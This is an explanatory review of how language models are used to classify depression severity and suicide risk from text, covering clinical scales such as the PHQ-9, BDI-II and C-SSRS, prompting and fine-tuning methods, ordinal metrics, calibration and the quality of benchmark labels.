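# Language models as classifiers of depression severity and suicide risk, and how their labels relate to clinical scales

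## What do the clinical scales for depression and suicide risk measure?

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions about new text, including questions about its writer. Researchers use them to classify depression severity and suicide risk from forum posts, chatbot conversations and interview transcripts. The model returns a level such as "moderate depression" or "suicidal ideation" (thoughts of suicide). Researchers hope to reach people who never fill in a questionnaire or see a clinician, and to notice sooner when someone is getting worse.

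The names of these levels come from psychiatry, where clinicians grade depression and suicidal thinking using a diagnostic manual, questionnaires and structured interviews. The same word can mean different things in each. For example, "mild" in the manual describes a person with a diagnosable illness, but people rated "mild" on the most common questionnaire usually don't have one.

### The diagnosis of major depression

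Most research on depression relies on the definition in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The fifth edition, DSM-5, came out in 2013, and a revision of its text, DSM-5-TR, in 2022. The manual lists nine symptoms of a major depressive episode:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities
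3. a marked change in appetite or weight
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. restlessness or slowing that other people can see
6. fatigue or loss of energy
7. feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
8. trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
9. recurrent thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts, or a suicide plan or attempt

A diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. Most of the symptoms must occur nearly every day, and together they must be a change from how the person was before.

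A diagnosis of depression requires not only enough symptoms but also an episode that causes significant distress or impairs the person's work, relationships or other important parts of life. The clinician has to exclude drugs, medication and physical illness as the cause, consider whether a psychotic disorder explains the symptoms better, and ask about past mania or hypomania (periods of abnormally high mood and energy), which usually point to bipolar disorder.

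After diagnosing an episode, clinicians grade its severity using what the manual calls specifiers. An episode is mild if the person has few or no symptoms beyond the required five, finds the symptoms distressing but manageable, and functions slightly worse than usual. It is severe if the person has well over five symptoms, finds them seriously distressing and unmanageable, and functions much worse than usual. Moderate episodes fall between the two. The specifiers have no numerical cut-offs, and they combine the number of symptoms with their intensity and the impairment they cause.

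Major depression of any severity, including mild, requires at least five symptoms. Someone with three symptoms does not have mild major depression, but may have a different depressive disorder and may be suffering a good deal.

### Questionnaires and clinician ratings

An interview that covers all of this takes time, so clinics often start with a questionnaire. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) introduced a short one with nine items, one for each symptom. The items are based on the previous edition of the manual, DSM-IV, but DSM-5 kept the list of symptoms almost unchanged. Patients mark how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27, and cut-offs at 5, 10, 15 and 20 divide it into five bands. A further question, which doesn't count toward the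 total, asks how difficult the problems have made work, home life and getting along with people.

Kroenke and colleagues chose the cut-offs partly because clinicians could easily remember them, and partly because other cut-offs made no noticeable difference to how the bands related to patients' functioning. The cut-off between 14 and 15 doesn't mark any particular change in a person's condition.

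Many studies use the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's ninth item, on thoughts of death and self-harm. Its total therefore runs from 0 to 24 and does not directly measure suicidal thoughts. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes the omitted item as a critical indicator of severity.

The Beck Depression Inventory, second edition (BDI-II), is longer, with 21 items. Each item offers a group of statements worth 0 to 3 points, and the patient picks the one that best fits the last two weeks. The inventory also covers symptoms outside the manual's list, including pessimism, crying, irritability and self-criticism. The same score can indicate different severity depending on the edition. In a survey of young people in Nairobi, *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness,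 post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Ndetei, Mutiso and colleagues (2025) used the original 1961 inventory and counted 21 to 30 points as moderate depression, but on the BDI-II a score of 29 or more is severe.

A clinician scores the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression and the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) after an interview, and can use information the patient never mentions. The MADRS has one item for the sadness a patient reports and another for the sadness the clinician can see and hear. Clinician scoring also takes more time and training. According to Kroenke and colleagues, the Hamilton scale takes a clinician 15 to 30 minutes, and raters need substantial training before they agree reasonably well; the MADRS is about half as long but still needs a trained clinician. Several sets of cut-offs are in use for these scales, and the table gives one common set for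 each.

| Scale | Who scores it | Items | Range | Period | Bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Patient | 9 | 0–27 | 2 weeks | 0–4 minimal, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe, 20–27 severe |
| PHQ-8 | Patient | 8 | 0–24 | 2 weeks | Same cut-offs as PHQ-9 |
| BDI-II | Patient | 21 | 0–63 | 2 weeks | 0–13 minimal, 14–19 mild, 20–28 moderate, 29–63 severe |
| MADRS | Clinician | 10 | 0–60 | Usually 1 week | 7–19 mild, 20–34 moderate, 35–60 severe |
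| Hamilton (17-item form) | Clinician | 17 | 0–52 | Usually 1 week | 8–16 mild, 17–23 moderate, 24 and over severe |

### Why a score is not a diagnosis

A hypothetical nurse who has recently moved to night shifts fills in the PHQ-9 at a routine appointment. The first column of numbers below shows the nurse's answers. The second shows different answers the nurse might have given, with the same total.

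| PHQ-9 item | Actual answers | Alternative answers |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 1 | 2 |
| Low mood | 1 | 2 |
| Sleep problems | 3 | 2 |
| Tiredness | 3 | 2 |
| Appetite problems | 2 | 0 |
| Feeling like a failure | 0 | 2 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 2 |
| Slowed down or restless | 1 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Both totals fall in the moderate band, but the PHQ-9 has a second scoring method based on the manual's rule. An item counts as a symptom if the patient marks at least "more than half the days", except that any answer above zero counts for the item on death and self-harm. Major depression requires at least five symptoms, including at least one of the two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest. The nurse's actual answers yield three symptoms, all of which night work can cause, and neither is a core symptom.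 The alternative answers yield six, including both core symptoms, and so meet the rule for major depression.

Even then, the nurse's answers do not establish a diagnosis. The manual requires most symptoms to occur nearly every day, and none of the alternative answers reports that frequency. Kroenke and colleagues deliberately chose a lower threshold, because requiring "nearly every day" identified only 37% of the patients whom an interviewer diagnosed with major depression, while "more than half the days" identified 73%. A clinician would still have to establish how often the symptoms occur and how far they impair the nurse's life. If the nurse had an underactive thyroid or a past manic episode, the same answers would lead to a different diagnosis.

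A patient can meet the symptom rule with a much lower total than another patient who fails it. Someone who scores 2 on four items, including low mood, 1 on the item about death and self-harm, and 0 on the rest meets the rule with a total of 9, in the mild band. Someone who scores 1 on each of the two core items and 3 on the other seven fails it with a total of 23, in the severe band. Such extreme patterns must be rare, but a total from 9 to 23 is not enough to determine whether someone meets the rule.

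Scores and diagnoses also differ among real patients, though less dramatically. Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 primary care patients by telephone without seeing their PHQ-9 scores. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had another depressive disorder and 33 had none. Of the 120 who scored in the mild band, from 5 to 9, only 4 had major depression and 93 had no depressive disorder, so most patients with "mild" scores did not have what DSM-5 calls mild major depression. The proportions with a disorder would be higher in a psychiatric clinic, since only 7% of this sample had major depression.

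### The Columbia scale for suicidal thoughts and behavior

Depression questionnaires cover suicide only briefly. The ninth item of the PHQ-9 combines thoughts of being better off dead with thoughts of hurting oneself, so a person who sometimes wishes not to wake up can give the same answer as a person who thinks about self-injury but does not want to die. Clinicians distinguish passive ideation, a wish to be dead, from active ideation, thoughts of killing oneself. They also need to know about intent, plans and past acts.

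The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) covers all of these. Researchers had traditionally placed passive thoughts, intent and behavior along a single line. According to the validation study *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011), the scale's developers instead set out to measure ideation and behavior as separate domains. In the full interview form, Posner, Brent and colleagues (2009), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, define five levels of ideation:

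1. **Wish to be dead.** The person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up. This is passive ideation; the other four levels are active.
2. **Non-specific active thoughts.** The person has thought of suicide in general terms, with no method, intent or plan.
3. **Active thoughts with a method, without intent.** The person has considered at least one way but has no specific plan and does not intend to act.
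4. **Active thoughts with some intent, without a specific plan.**
5. **Active thoughts with a plan and intent.** The person has worked out at least some of the details and has some intention of carrying them out.

The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions, and the other three only if the person says yes to the second. The interviewer rates each level twice, once for the time in life when the person felt most suicidal and once for the past month.

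Five more questions measure the intensity of the most severe ideation: how often the thoughts come, how long they last, how well the person can control them, whether anything deters the person from acting, and the reasons for them. Frequency, for example, runs from less than once a week (1) to many times each day (5). A higher level of ideation does not always mean higher intensity, since someone at level 2 may have the thoughts more often than someone at level 4.

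Behavior has its own part of the form, covering the whole of life and the past three months. Posner and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

- An **actual attempt** is a potentially self-injurious act with at least some wish to die. It need not cause any injury, and the interviewer may infer intent from the circumstances even if the person denies it.
- In an **interrupted attempt**, something or someone else stops the person before the act begins.
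- In an **aborted attempt**, the person takes steps toward the act and then stops without outside intervention.
- **Preparatory acts** go beyond words or thoughts but fall short of an attempt, such as giving away valued possessions or writing a note.

The interviewer records non-suicidal self-injury separately from these, using a direct question on the form about whether the person hurt themselves to relieve stress or feel better, with no intention of dying. Because the categories differ by intent, a description of the injury alone is often not enough to tell which one applies.

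The interviewer rates lethality last. The first, most recent and most lethal actual attempts each get a score for physical damage, from 0 (none or very minor) to 5 (death). If an attempt caused no damage, the interviewer also rates how dangerous it could have been, from 0 to 2.

All this produces a profile, not a total score. The five levels of ideation are ordered, while the kinds of behavior are categories. In *Toward integrating clinical and non-clinical associates of suicidality to inform potential intervention*, Ndetei, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) had 1,972 young people in Nairobi complete the scale by themselves. They checked whether answers to its items were consistent with one another, but said explicitly that they were not proposing a combined score.

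### The six-question screener and its risk bands

Few settings can accommodate the full interview. The short version, in Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026), has one question for each of the five levels of ideation and a sixth about behavior. Everyone answers questions 1, 2 and 6, and those who answer yes to question 2 also answer questions 3 to 5. The sixth question asks whether the person has ever done, started or prepared to do anything to end their life and, if so, whether that was within the past three months. A yes can therefore mean an actual, interrupted or aborted attempt, or a preparatory act.

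The period covered varies between versions of the scale. The 2026 form covers ideation both in the past month and at its lifetime worst, whereas the "Recent" version of the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008) covers only the past month. Expectations about who asks the questions also vary. Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)*, a page for prospective users, describes questions that anyone can ask without mental health training. Posner and colleagues intended the full form for people trained to use it, and left the final determination to the interviewer's judgment.

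The screener's result, which Columbia University calls a "score", is one of three bands, depending on which questions the person answers yes to. The most detailed rules are in Columbia University's *SAFE-T Protocol with C-SSRS (Columbia Risk and Protective Factors)* (2026), a form that combines the questions with a checklist of risk and protective factors. Any one entry in the middle column is enough to assign the band.

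| Band | What places a person there | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Ideation with intent, with or without a plan (questions 4 or 5), in the past month; or suicidal behavior in the past three months | Stay with the person and begin the local process for psychiatric admission |
| Moderate | Ideation with a method but no plan or intent (question 3) in the past month; or suicidal behavior more than three months ago; or many risk factors and few protective ones | Judge whether further evaluation is necessary; outpatient referral |
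| Low | A wish to die or non-specific thoughts (questions 1 or 2); or modifiable risk factors with strong protective ones; or no reported history of ideation or behavior | Outpatient referral |

Staff use these bands to decide what to do next. A higher-numbered question does not always lead to a higher band. For example, a yes to question 6 about something ten years ago leads to the moderate band, while a yes to question 4 about last week leads to the high band. The low band includes both people who have never had a suicidal thought and people who think about killing themselves but have no method in mind. The form also quotes the American Psychiatric Association's practice guideline, under which estimating risk is a clinical judgment because no study had found a set of factors that specifically predicts suicide.

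### Suicidal behavior in the DSM

DSM-5 has no equivalent of these bands. It counts thoughts of death, suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts together as one of the nine symptoms of a depressive episode. A person can therefore have severe depression without suicidal thoughts, and a suicidal person may not meet the criteria for depression.

DSM-5 (2013) included a proposed "suicidal behavior disorder" in its section on conditions that need further study, which clinicians are not supposed to use for diagnosis. The proposal required a suicide attempt within the past 24 months. Ideation and preparatory acts did not qualify, and non-suicidal self-injury had a separate proposal. In 2022, DSM-5-TR added codes for recording that a patient, with or without a diagnosis, has current or past suicidal behavior or non-suicidal self-injury. Neither edition sorts ideation into levels or people into low, moderate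 and high risk, so any such levels attributed to DSM-5 in a dataset must come from another source.

### Reliability, validity and who was assessed

A scale is reliable if its ratings agree between two occasions for the same patient, between two raters of the same patient, or among the items of one questionnaire. Kroenke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between patients' original PHQ-9 scores and their scores when interviewers repeated the questionnaire by telephone within 48 hours, where 1 would be perfect.

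A scale's validity, meaning whether it measures what its makers say it does, is harder to establish. One test compares the scale with an accepted standard. Of the patients who had major depression according to the telephone interview, 88% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 (its sensitivity at that cut-off), and 88% of those without it scored below 10 (its specificity). Another test checks whether scores relate to other measures as they should if the scale works. Primary care patients in the PHQ-9's minimal band reported an average of 2.4 days in the past three months when symptoms had disrupted their usual activities, against 28.1 days in the severe band. For the C-SSRS, *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* reports that level of ideation had a correlation of 0.80 with the Beck inventory's suicide item but only 0.27 with an item on disturbed sleep, as expected if the scale measures suicidal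 thinking rather than general misery. How closely clinicians and scales agree about the same person, and whether a risk level predicts suicide, are larger questions.

Labels can be reliable without being valid, including the reference labels against which researchers score a language model. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025), psychologists and trained C-SSRS assessors read 1,200 posts from a Reddit forum on suicide and gave each a severity level. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82 (kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). But nobody asked the writers the Columbia questions. The agreement is evidence that the annotators read the posts alike, but it doesn't show how the writers would have answered, for example about a plan they did not mention.

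A person-assessed score comes from the writer or speaker, through a questionnaire or an interview. Tieleman and colleagues used PHQ-9 scores from 3,953 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who had filled in the questionnaire before their first conversation. Such scores can be wrong. In a check of the transcripts, 7.1% of users had given the same answer to every item, which may indicate careless responding. A language model judge found direct evidence against the overall score in 10.1% of transcripts, and in a third of those from users who had scored in the minimal band.

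## How does a language model assign a severity level, and how is it scored?

On the PHQ-9, the moderate band begins at 10 points. A forum post has no points, so the boundary between "mild" and "moderate" has to come from somewhere else: the wording of a prompt, what the model learned in training, a fixed rule, or examples that people have already labeled. The choice can change the answer, as this invented post shows:

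> Third week of lying awake until four. I drag myself through work with no energy and can't follow what people tell me. Skipped climbing again, I just don't care about it anymore. When my sister was depressed she cried every day.

### Asking for a level

The simplest method is a direct prompt, which needs no labeled data. Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, gave models a post and told them to reply with one word from a list ordered from lowest to highest severity: minimum, mild, moderate, severe. The prompt didn't define these words, so the boundaries between levels depended on how each model had learned to use them. For the invented post, a model might answer "severe" without showing the reader why.

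In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chen asked the model to state which depressive symptoms were and weren't evident and how strongly the post expressed each one, then give the level on a final line. A model might list the poor sleep, exhaustion and loss of interest, add that the writer still goes to work, and answer "moderate". The model still sets the boundaries between levels, and the method still needs no labels. Chen switched off the models' built-in hidden reasoning because it would have made the direct prompt a kind of chain-of-thought too.

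A prompt can also include a few labeled examples. Merzougui, Dias and colleagues tried up to three in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Depression Symptom Estimation*.

The wording of a prompt can change how many people a model scores at or above a cutoff, even if the prompt never mentions the cutoff. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had 11 models rate 189 interviews on the PHQ-8 scale, using many combinations of wording and answer format. Telling the models to count only symptoms that people explicitly reported lowered the median share of people scoring 10 or more by 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share by a median of 21 points without changing the meaning of the questions.

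### Counting symptoms

Criteria extraction splits the task in two: the model reports symptoms, and a rule turns them into a level. Chen's prompt listed the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and asked the model to mark each as present, absent or unclear, copying a phrase from the post as evidence for every "present". The prompt didn't mention severity levels at all. The invented post might produce this:

| Symptom | Mark | Evidence |
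|---|---|---|
| Loss of interest | Present | "I just don't care about it anymore" |
| Sleep problems | Present | "lying awake until four" |
| Fatigue | Present | "no energy" |
| Trouble concentrating | Present | "can't follow what people tell me" |
| Low mood, appetite, worthlessness, slowing or restlessness, self-harm | Unclear | None |

Chen first set fixed thresholds without looking at any labels: no symptoms meant minimum, one or two mild, three or four moderate, and five or more severe. With a count of four, the invented post is moderate. The top threshold is the DSM-5 minimum for a major depressive episode, so Chen's "severe" starts at the same count as mild major depression in DSM-5. Chen divided the lower counts evenly because the manual doesn't cover them.

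Chen also fitted thresholds by trying every possible set on 600 labeled posts and keeping the one that agreed best with the labels, then applied it unchanged to new posts. On one dataset, the thresholds fitted for two of the three models rated a post "severe" if the model found at least three symptoms. Under that rule the invented post is severe, although the model has found the same four symptoms. The thresholds were so low because the models found fewer than one symptom per post on average.

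Fitting thresholds to labeled posts makes the rule follow the labelers' judgments. This can be useful, but it complicates comparisons between methods. Chen argues that when researchers compare criteria extraction with fitted thresholds against a prompt that uses no labels, the difference mostly reflects the value of the labels.

With either kind of threshold, a clinician can check the quoted phrases and reject a symptom. But the count treats "unclear" as "absent", so a writer who doesn't mention a symptom gets the same count as one who doesn't have it.

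### Filling in a questionnaire

A model can also score each questionnaire item instead of only marking it present. Merzougui and colleagues had models read interview transcripts, score the eight PHQ-8 items from 0 to 3 and add up the scores. A total of 10 or more counted as depressed. In *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) did the same for the 21 items of the BDI-II, using a Reddit user's whole posting history. For each item, their software found the posts closest in meaning to the four possible answers. A language model then read those posts and chose a score.

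This needs no labeled data, and the boundaries come from published cut-offs, which can differ. Ravenda and colleagues used the bands of eRisk, a series of shared tasks for detecting mental health risks online: 0–9 minimal, 10–18 mild, 19–29 moderate and 30–63 severe. The usual BDI-II bands start "mild" at 14. Suppose a model gives the invented writer 2 points each for loss of pleasure, loss of interest, loss of energy, sleep, concentration and fatigue, and 0 for everything else. The total of 12 is mild on the eRisk bands but minimal on the usual ones.

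Searching by meaning can also turn up the wrong evidence. The sentence about the sister closely matches the BDI-II item on crying, but it isn't about the writer. In *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, Manduru and Domeniconi (2026) therefore had a model extract only phrases in which writers describe themselves, and then check again that the evidence was about the writer.

The model also appeared to treat repetition as a sign of severity. When Manduru and Domeniconi gave it every extracted phrase, the number of phrases about an item correlated with the model's score (about 0.5) but hardly at all with the user's real answer (0.02 to 0.03). Selecting a small, varied set of phrases for each item brought the scores closer to the users' own.

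Many systems score a questionnaire item as 0 if they find no evidence for it, which lowers the totals of people who write little about their symptoms. Manduru and Domeniconi left such items unscored in their main test. This avoids assuming that an unmentioned symptom is absent, but an incomplete questionnaire has no total and so no severity level.

### Learning from labeled examples

Fine-tuning trains a model further on labeled texts so that its answers resemble the labels. A fine-tuned model would give the invented post the level that annotators tended to give similar posts, even if their idea of "moderate" was unusual.

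Li, Li and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, fine-tuned a model on 1,635 Reddit posts by 153 people, each labeled with one of four suicide risk levels. They wrote a card for each level, with a definition and rules for what to include and exclude. The model answers yes or no to each card and assigns the level with the strongest "yes". Training on the labels adjusts how readily the model answers yes to each card. Li and colleagues never split one person's posts between training and test data, because a model might otherwise score well by recognizing a writer.

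An option that needs less computation leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In Kim, Imieye and Yin's *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings*, GPT-4o described the writer's mental state in a sentence or two. For the invented post, this might be "The writer is exhausted and withdrawn and has lost interest in a favorite activity." A second program converted the description into 768 numbers, and a simple classifier used them to predict the severity level. The classifier learned the boundaries between levels from 70% of about 33,000 labeled posts.

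The small classifier can also take the language model's internal state as input instead of a written description. Merzougui and colleagues tested this, and Li and colleagues used it in a second version of their system to compare the four cards.

### Voting

Several models or prompts can also vote on a label. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) uses three prompts to decide whether a post is suicidal: one responds to subtle signs, one requires strong evidence, and one is meant to balance the two. The votes count equally, and BERT, a smaller and older language model, breaks ties. The prompts need no labeled data, but BERT had to be fine-tuned on a large labeled dataset. Another version replaces the prompts with small classifiers and uses labeled posts to set the weight of each vote.

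Song and colleagues had only two categories. With four levels, three prompts might produce three different labels for the invented post, such as mild, moderate and severe, leaving no majority. A developer then needs another rule, such as taking the middle label. The choice of prompts also affects the boundaries between levels, since two sensitive prompts and one strict prompt will produce higher levels than one sensitive prompt and two strict ones.

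### Metrics for ordered levels

Researchers score each of these methods by comparing its answers with reference labels. Severity levels have an order, so calling a severe post moderate is a smaller error than calling it minimal. Many common metrics don't account for this. Measuring only whether items are in the right order is not enough either. Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, give the example of three items that belong in "high", "low" and "very low". A system that labels them "very high", "high" and "low" orders them perfectly but gets all three labels wrong.

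In the formulas below, severity levels are numbered from 0 (minimal) to 3 (severe), *y* is a post's reference label, *ŷ* is the label the classifier assigned, *n* is the number of posts, and Σ sums over all posts.

- Accuracy = posts with the right level ÷ *n*
- Recall for a level = posts correctly given that level ÷ posts that really have it
- Precision for a level = posts correctly given that level ÷ all posts given that level
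- F1 for a level = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0 if the classifier gets none right
- Macro F1 = the sum of the F1 values ÷ the number of levels
- Mean absolute error = Σ|*ŷ* − *y*| ÷ *n*
- Quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − Σ(*ŷ* − *y*)² ÷ [Σ*y*² + Σ*ŷ*² − (2/*n*) × Σ*y* × Σ*ŷ*]

Recall on the top class is recall for "severe". Some papers also report micro F1, which is calculated over all posts pooled together and equals accuracy when each post has exactly one level.

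*On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) derives this shortcut formula for kappa from the usual definition. The numerator is the sum of the squared errors. The denominator is the sum expected if the classifier's answers were shuffled at random among the posts. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than shuffling.

Squaring the error makes a three-level error count nine times as much as a one-level error. Both kappa and mean absolute error treat all steps between neighboring levels as equal. Amigó and colleagues object that the order of the levels alone doesn't justify this, since the step from minimal to mild may differ in size from the step from moderate to severe.

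### Ten posts, three classifiers

Suppose that seven of ten posts are minimal, one is mild, one is moderate and one is severe. Classifier A labels every post "minimal", classifier B rates several posts one level too high, and classifier C mislabels one post.

| True level | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (7 posts) | 7 minimal | 4 minimal, 3 mild | 7 minimal |
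| Mild (1) | Minimal | Moderate | Mild |
| Moderate (1) | Minimal | Severe | Moderate |
| Severe (1) | Minimal | Severe | Moderate |

For kappa, the true levels add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and their squares to 14.

A's squared errors are 1, 4 and 9, which total 14. A's answers are all the same, so shuffling them changes nothing. The expected total is therefore also 14, and kappa is 1 − 14/14 = 0.

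B makes five errors of one level each, so its squared errors total 5. Its answers are four 0s, three 1s, one 2 and two 3s, which sum to 11, and their squares sum to 25. The expected total is 14 + 25 − (2/10) × 6 × 11 = 25.8, so kappa is 1 − 5/25.8 ≈ 0.81.

C has a total squared error of 1. Its answers add up to 5 and their squares to 9, so the expected total is 14 + 9 − (2/10) × 6 × 5 = 17, and kappa is 1 − 1/17 ≈ 0.94.

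| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Macro F1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Recall on "severe" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

A is more accurate than B only because most posts are at the minimal level, and it would never identify anyone who needed help. B has a kappa of 0.81 even though it rates half the posts too high. C has the highest kappa but misses the only severe post.

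Perfect recall on "severe" can also mislead. B labels two posts severe but is right about only one, and a classifier that labeled every post severe would also have a recall of 1. With a single severe post, recall can only be 0 or 1, so a real test needs many more. Chen's two test sets had 56 and 50 severe posts.

Macro F1 gives the rare levels the same weight as the common one, so A's errors on the rare levels lower its score substantially. It also gives no partial credit for being close, so B scores 0 for both mild and moderate, although its answers there are only one level off.

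A and B have nearly the same mean absolute error. *An ordinal CNN approach for the assessment of neurological damage* (2021), a study of Parkinson's disease, warns that this metric can be misleading when some levels are rare, and suggests also calculating it for each level. Averaging the mean absolute errors for the four levels gives 1.5 for A and about 0.61 for B.

Kappa also depends on the mix of posts. Suppose there were 77 minimal posts instead of seven, and B again called three in seven of them mild. Recall for every level would stay the same, but kappa would fall from 0.81 to 0.44. A kappa from a depression forum therefore can't be compared directly with one from a general forum, where fewer people are depressed.

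Questionnaire methods have their own metrics. eRisk reports how many items a system gets exactly right, how close its item scores are, how close its total is, and how many people it places in the right severity band. The score for each person's total is (63 − the difference between the predicted and actual totals) ÷ 63. A total that is 10 points off still scores 0.84, even though eRisk's mild band is less than 10 points wide. A system can also get the total exactly right when its item errors cancel out, for example by scoring sleep too high and sadness too low.

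### Rating too high or too low

B's answers are on average half a level too high, and A's are on average 0.6 of a level too low. These are calibration errors, which for severity levels means that a model's answers are systematically too high or too low. Researchers also use the word "calibration" for probabilities. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026), for instance, describes forecasts as calibrated if events given a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time.

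Poor calibration is different from poor ranking. B never rates a less severe post above a more severe one, so most of its errors are easy to fix. Changing every "mild" to "minimal" and every "moderate" to "mild" makes nine of its ten answers correct. Relabeling can't fix the remaining error because B gave the moderate and the severe post the same label. It can't help A either, because A gave every post the same label.

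A badly calibrated model may still rank people correctly, just as a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place, Lin's comparison, may still order them correctly by weight. Lin measured ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with a lower score. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom had PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more, Qwen would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

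A small number of labels can correct much of this error. Lin used 40 labeled people to reset each model's threshold, so that the model flagged about the same share of them as the questionnaire did. Average accuracy on the remaining people rose from 61% to 75%. Chen used 600 labeled posts to relabel the models' answers, allowing only changes that kept the levels in order.

Sometimes a model's bias varies along the scale, so shifting every answer by the same amount won't fix it. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this with hate speech. Nine language models ordered comments much as people did (correlation 0.92), but seemed to report the most extreme features, such as calls for genocide, only when the evidence was far stronger than people required.

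A model's scores can also be too spread out. In *HiPAD* (2026), a fine-tuned language model was better than an older model at telling depressed from non-depressed people, but its scores ranged more widely and fixed cut-offs between three levels worked less well. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a more detailed correction, which uses labeled interviews to adjust the scores for the eight PHQ-8 items separately before adding them up.

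Corrections don't always work in new settings. Lin measured how much each model overestimated severity in the first set of interviews and subtracted that amount from its ratings in a second set, which used automatic transcripts and an automated interviewer. Models that had overestimated severity now underestimated it, and the median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more.

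## What do the depression severity labels in benchmarks stand for?

Fitting a model's answers to a dataset's reference labels is useful only if those labels are meaningful. Six depression datasets use clinical vocabulary, but only two of them, eRisk and DAIC-WOZ, contain clinical scores, which come from a questionnaire that the writer or speaker filled in. In the other four, DEPTWEET, DepSign, DepSeverity and PRIMATE, someone labelled each post by reading it, without assessing its writer.

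### Labels from the writers and speakers themselves

For eRisk's questionnaire task, Reddit users filled in the BDI-II, and systems predict their answers from everything they have posted. The label therefore describes a person, and the severity levels are bands of that person's BDI-II score. Chen describes another eRisk task, in which systems rank sentences by their relevance to each BDI-II symptom. Those labels indicate whether a sentence is about sleep, for example, not how badly the writer sleeps.

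DAIC-WOZ has 189 English interviews, in which participants talked to an animated interviewer controlled by hidden operators. Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, and their total scores are the labels. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 datasets, including the larger collection these interviews belong to, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus. It also lists a set of 275 interviews with a virtual agent that have PHQ-8 labels. Scores from clinicians are harder to find, at least in English. Five of the 45 datasets used the Hamilton scale or the MADRS, and four of those are in Chinese and one is in Korean.

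A questionnaire score can still be a poor match for the text it labels. The BDI-II and the PHQ-8 cover the last two weeks, but a posting history may go back years and an interview may focus on the past. If someone wrote about despair three years ago and has since recovered, the correct label is "minimal", and a model that treats the old posts as current will get it wrong.

### Labels from reading a post

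For *DEPTWEET*, Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) labeled single tweets. They worked with two psychologists to compile 88 keywords, such as "exhausted", "bored" and "nap", for the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, and used them to collect 344,657 tweets. A tweet can contain a keyword without describing a symptom. For example, one of their sample tweets for sleep problems is about timing sleep around a power cut.

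Ninety crowdworkers attended two long training sessions and received a document describing four levels: non-depressed, mild, moderate and severe. The definitions drew on the DSM-5, the PHQ-9 and a mood scale from the charity Bipolar UK. Three workers read each tweet, and the label that at least two chose became the reference label. The team discarded 2,510 tweets that received three different labels, along with some damaged ones, which left 40,191. About 81% of these were labelled non-depressed, 13% mild, 4.5% moderate and 1.8% severe.

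The workers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.36 overall, 0.45 for "severe" and only 0.27 for "mild". Kabir and colleagues argue that severity is subjective, so disagreement needn't make the dataset less reliable. That is reasonable if the labels are meant to record readers' impressions of a tweet, but if "mild" is meant to stand for a clinical category, it shouldn't depend so much on which three people read the tweet.

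Their quality check couldn't catch this kind of error because it used only tweets that were obviously non-depressed. The team hid 30 of these in each file of 1,500 tweets and replaced any worker who mislabeled more than 10% of them. A worker who confused mild with severe depression would still have passed.

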